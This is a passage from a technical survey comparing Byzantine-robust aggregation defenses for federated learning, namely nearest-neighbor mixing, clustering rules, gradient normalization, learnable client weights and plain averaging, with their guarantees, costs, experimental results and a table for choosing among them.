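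NNM, by contrast, adds computation but didn't lower the breakdown point. The base aggregators lost accuracy with more than six attackers, but with NNM they stayed accurate with nine attackers among 20 participants. This fits the NNM theorem, which covers any $f$ below $n/2$.

TQ still had the highest accuracy at every number of attackers, whether or not the other defenses used pre-aggregation. But Wang and colleagues tested only one attack in this comparison, inner-product manipulation with very long vectors. Such vectors are easy to drop, so the test favors TQ, and it probably also favors NNM over the base aggregators alone.

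Wang and colleagues also varied the heterogeneity, with six attackers among 20 clients, by changing how much of the training data they sorted by label before dividing it among the clients. They distributed the rest at random. NNM helped the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and clipping when at most 60% of the data was sorted. Above 80%, all of these combinations failed. Wang and colleagues explain that honest updates are then so far apart that their nearest neighbors can easily include attackers' updates. Bucketing failed at every level of heterogeneity because 30% of the clients were attackers, which is above its limit of 25%.

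### Averaging one well-chosen cluster

Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, treat aggregation as a clustering problem. The server looks for a group of $n-f$ updates that lie close together and returns their average. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so they use an approximation:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f$ nearest updates, including the update itself.
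2. It scores the group by the sum of squared distances to that update (1-mean) or by the largest distance (1-center).
3. It returns the average of the group with the lowest score.

The 1-mean version is closely related to NNM with Krum. Its score is the Krum score with $n-f$ neighbors, and its output is the vector that NNM would compute for the selected client. It selects a client first and mixes only once, while NNM mixes every update before Krum selects one.

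This order gives a much better guarantee. The 1-mean coefficient is at most $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$, the same bound as for the trimmed mean. The earlier input on which NNM does harm also works against the 1-mean rule, because the majority's nearest neighbors still include the attackers. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, that input shows the true coefficient is at least 0.22, and the formula limits it to 0.35.

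For the 1-center rule, Yi and colleagues give

$$\kappa=\frac{8f^2+2f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}.$$

The $f^2$ makes this worse in larger systems even if the share of attackers stays the same. With 5% attackers, it is 2.46 for 100 clients and 23.6 for 1,000. The rule has a better guarantee relative to the largest distance between two honest updates, which is useful when clients hold similar data. But a single client with rare data can make that distance very large.

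The next table lists these coefficients and the server's work per round for 100 clients and 10 million parameters. The operation counts are estimates based on ten iterations for the clipping rules and TQ.

| Method | $\kappa$, 5 of 100 | $\kappa$, 4 of 17 | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNM with Krum | 3.09 | 23.8 | 392 |
| NNM with trimmed mean | 0.57 | 11.9 | over 244 |
| 1-center | 2.46 | 21.8 | 150 |
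| 1-mean | 0.35 | 3.85 | 150 |
| Centered clipping or TQ, true radius | 0.35 | 6.21 | 40–50 |
| Huber-type clipping | 0.12 | 1.60 | about 50 |
| Limit for any rule | 0.056 | 0.44 | |

If the server uses the inner-product shortcut from the previous section, NNM with Krum and the 1-mean rule both take about 102 billion operations, so the computational advantage disappears.

The experiments by Yi and colleagues don't show which method is more accurate, because their main results come from a two-phase version in which the server proposes two models and the clients vote for the one with the lower loss on a fresh batch. One model uses the average of the updates inside a cluster of suspiciously similar updates, and the other uses the average of those outside it. They added the vote because attackers can hide inside the honest updates or surround them, and the server may receive the same set of vectors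 in both cases. When it does, any fixed rule that beats plain averaging in one case does worse than averaging in the other.

With 14 attackers among 35 clients and homogeneous data, the two-phase versions scored at least 61% on a 62-class task of recognizing handwritten characters. The best baseline, centered clipping, fell to 20% in its worst case. But Yi and colleagues ran clipping with one fixed radius and the geometric median with only one iteration of its solver, and none of their six baselines used bucketing or NNM. On heterogeneous data with 20% attackers, plain averaging did best under inner-product manipulation. The majority vote also requires an extra exchange with the clients, and it may again favor those with common data.

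### Normalizing every gradient

The defense that needs the least computation scales every gradient to the same length and then averages them. Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2025) call this method Fed-NGA in *Efficient Federated Learning Against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*. With equal weights, each client contributes a vector of length $1/n$, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer one. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as one step of centered clipping that starts at zero and uses a radius shorter than every update.

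The server's computation grows as $dn$. For 100 clients and 10 million parameters, that is about 4 billion operations, compared with 244 billion for NNM alone. Zuo and colleagues prove that the method reaches the neighborhood of a stationary point on nonconvex losses, and that the remaining error disappears under further conditions. They also report that it ran faster and converged better than existing methods in their own experiments.

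However, normalizing can change the direction of the honest clients' average gradient. Suppose that 90 honest clients have gradient $-0.1$ and ten have gradient $+1$. Their average is $+0.01$, but the average of their normalized gradients is $-0.8$, so the model moves the wrong way even without attackers. This happens because normalizing discards the gradients' lengths, and with them the information that the ten clients have much more to gain from a change. An operator whose clients have gradients of very different lengths should check for this problem before choosing the method for its speed.

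### Learning how much weight each client gets

FedLAW, from Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learns a weight for each client along with the model. In each round, the server first collects the gradients $g_i$ and computes a trial model with the old weights. It sends out this model, and each client returns its loss $\ell_i$ and a new gradient. The server then computes

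$$h_i=w_i+\beta\left(\gamma\langle g_i,\hat g\rangle-\ell_i\right),$$

where $\hat g$ is the weighted average of the new gradients, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $\beta$ the step size for the weights. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with $\hat g$ and if its loss is low. The server keeps the $s$ largest values and turns them into weights that add up to one and stay below a cap.

The guarantee assumes that no attacker sends a gradient longer than the longest honest one, which the server has to enforce by clipping. Honest clients with rare data may have high losses, and the rule then gives them less weight. Attackers who behave well at first might also keep their influence, because $\beta$ shrinks to zero in the theory and the weights in the experiments mostly settled within 20 rounds.

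Parsa and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, with 200 clients and five runs per setting. One of them, Bulyan, selects updates with Krum and refines the result with a median. The table shows accuracy on MNIST when 40% of clients are attackers and the data is divided using the more heterogeneous of their two splits, in which each image has a 90% chance of going to the group of clients for its class. "Inverse gradient" means attackers send reversed gradients. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond wrongly to a hidden trigger, and the double attack combines attacks.

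| Method | Label flipping | Inverse gradient | Backdoor | Double | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW | 87.45% | 87.41% | 87.88% | 87.47% | 70.10% |
| Bulyan | 87.53% | 83.80% | 33.89% | 85.47% | 21.23% |
| Bulyan with bucketing | 85.36% | 81.44% | 72.17% | 83.50% | 29.98% |
| Geometric median with bucketing | 54.82% | 10.00% | 80.17% | 60.54% | 57.39% |
| Centered clipping with bucketing | 54.00% | 10.00% | 80.52% | 10.00% | 82.69% |
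| Plain average | 56.11% | 10.00% | 79.74% | 68.28% | 84.22% |

FedLAW's worst result is far better than any other method's, but under ALIE both the plain average and bucketed clipping beat it by more than 12 points. The comparison is also unfair to bucketing, which has no guarantee with 40% attackers. With 20% attackers, FedLAW leads bucketed Bulyan by only about two points under label flipping, inverse gradients, the double attack and ALIE.

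The clipping baseline also looks badly tuned. Under inverse gradients on the less heterogeneous split, clipping scored 73.78% and plain averaging 74.06% with 20% attackers, and both fell to 10% with 30% attackers. The clipping radius was probably too large to have much effect. These results don't show that FedLAW beats well-tuned clipping. Parsa and colleagues also didn't test NNM.

### When plain averaging is the better defense

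All the rules so far guard against clients that can send harmful vectors. Some attackers can only corrupt their data. For example, users of a company's email system might mark spam as legitimate to mislead its spam filter, but have no access to the software that computes the updates. Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that plain averaging can then beat the robust rules. (A longer version, with Vlaski as a fourth author, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.)

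The result depends on a bound on the attack. Every poisoned gradient must lie within a distance $A$ of the honest average gradient. The error of plain averaging is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j\ \text{poisoned}}(x_j-\bar x),$$

so its length is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule has an error of up to $\rho\xi$, where $\xi$ is the largest distance of an honest gradient from the honest average and $\rho$ measures the quality of the rule. No rule can have $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when at most a third of the clients are attackers. Plain averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever

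$$A<\frac{\xi}{1-2\delta},$$

or $A<1.25\,\xi$ with 10% attackers.

Wrong labels satisfy such a bound in softmax regression, a simple linear classifier. Each example's gradient is its input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, and a false label can change that difference only by a limited amount. When each honest client holds very different data, honest gradients lie about as far from their average as poisoned ones do, so $A$ is close to $\xi$. Peng and colleagues measured both distances during training and found them to be close on their most heterogeneous split, for neural networks as well.

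The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which had poisoned labels. When all clients had the same distribution, most rules did well. When each client held a single class, plain averaging did best, because each honest client was the only one with correct examples of its class, and a rule that ignored the client lost that class. On a less extreme split of MNIST (Dirichlet parameter 0.1), averaging was best when the attacker flipped up to 70% of its labels, but not when it flipped all of them. The comparison included the trimmed mean and centered clipping but neither bucketing nor NNM.

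Peng and colleagues describe the error of averaging as order-optimal for any share of poisoned clients, but it can still be large. In label-flipping tests by Parsa and colleagues, plain averaging scored 88.05% with 10% attackers, against 89.60% for FedLAW. With 40% attackers, averaging fell to 56%, while Bulyan stayed above 87%.

The bound also fails if an attacker can change the client software, because $A$ then has no limit. The server can restore a limit by clipping long updates, but attackers can still choose the most harmful direction for their updates.

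### Matching the defense to the system

The choices below are based on both the proofs and the experiments, and the boundaries between the choices are approximate. Before relying on a choice, an operator should test it on data split like the real clients' data, against at least the ALIE, sign-flipping and inner-product manipulation attacks, and measure accuracy separately for rare classes.

| Expected attackers | Heterogeneity | Type of attack | Server budget | Choice |
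|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below half | Weak | Any vector | Small | Geometric median or trimmed mean alone |
| Up to about 10% | Very strong | Wrong labels only | Minimal | Plain average |
| Up to about 10% | Moderate or strong | Any vector | Small, or secure aggregation hides the updates | Bucketing in pairs, then the geometric median |
| Below a third | Strong | Any vector, and a strong worst-case guarantee is essential | Grows with $n$ | Huber-type clipping without pre-aggregation |
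| 10% to just below half | Moderate | Unknown | Can afford $n^2$ | NNM, then the trimmed mean or geometric median |
| 25% to just below half | Strong | Mostly long, conspicuous vectors | Grows with $n$ | TQ |
| Up to about 40% | Strong | Several kinds at once | Grows with $n$, with two exchanges per round | FedLAW, for a moderate number of permanent clients |
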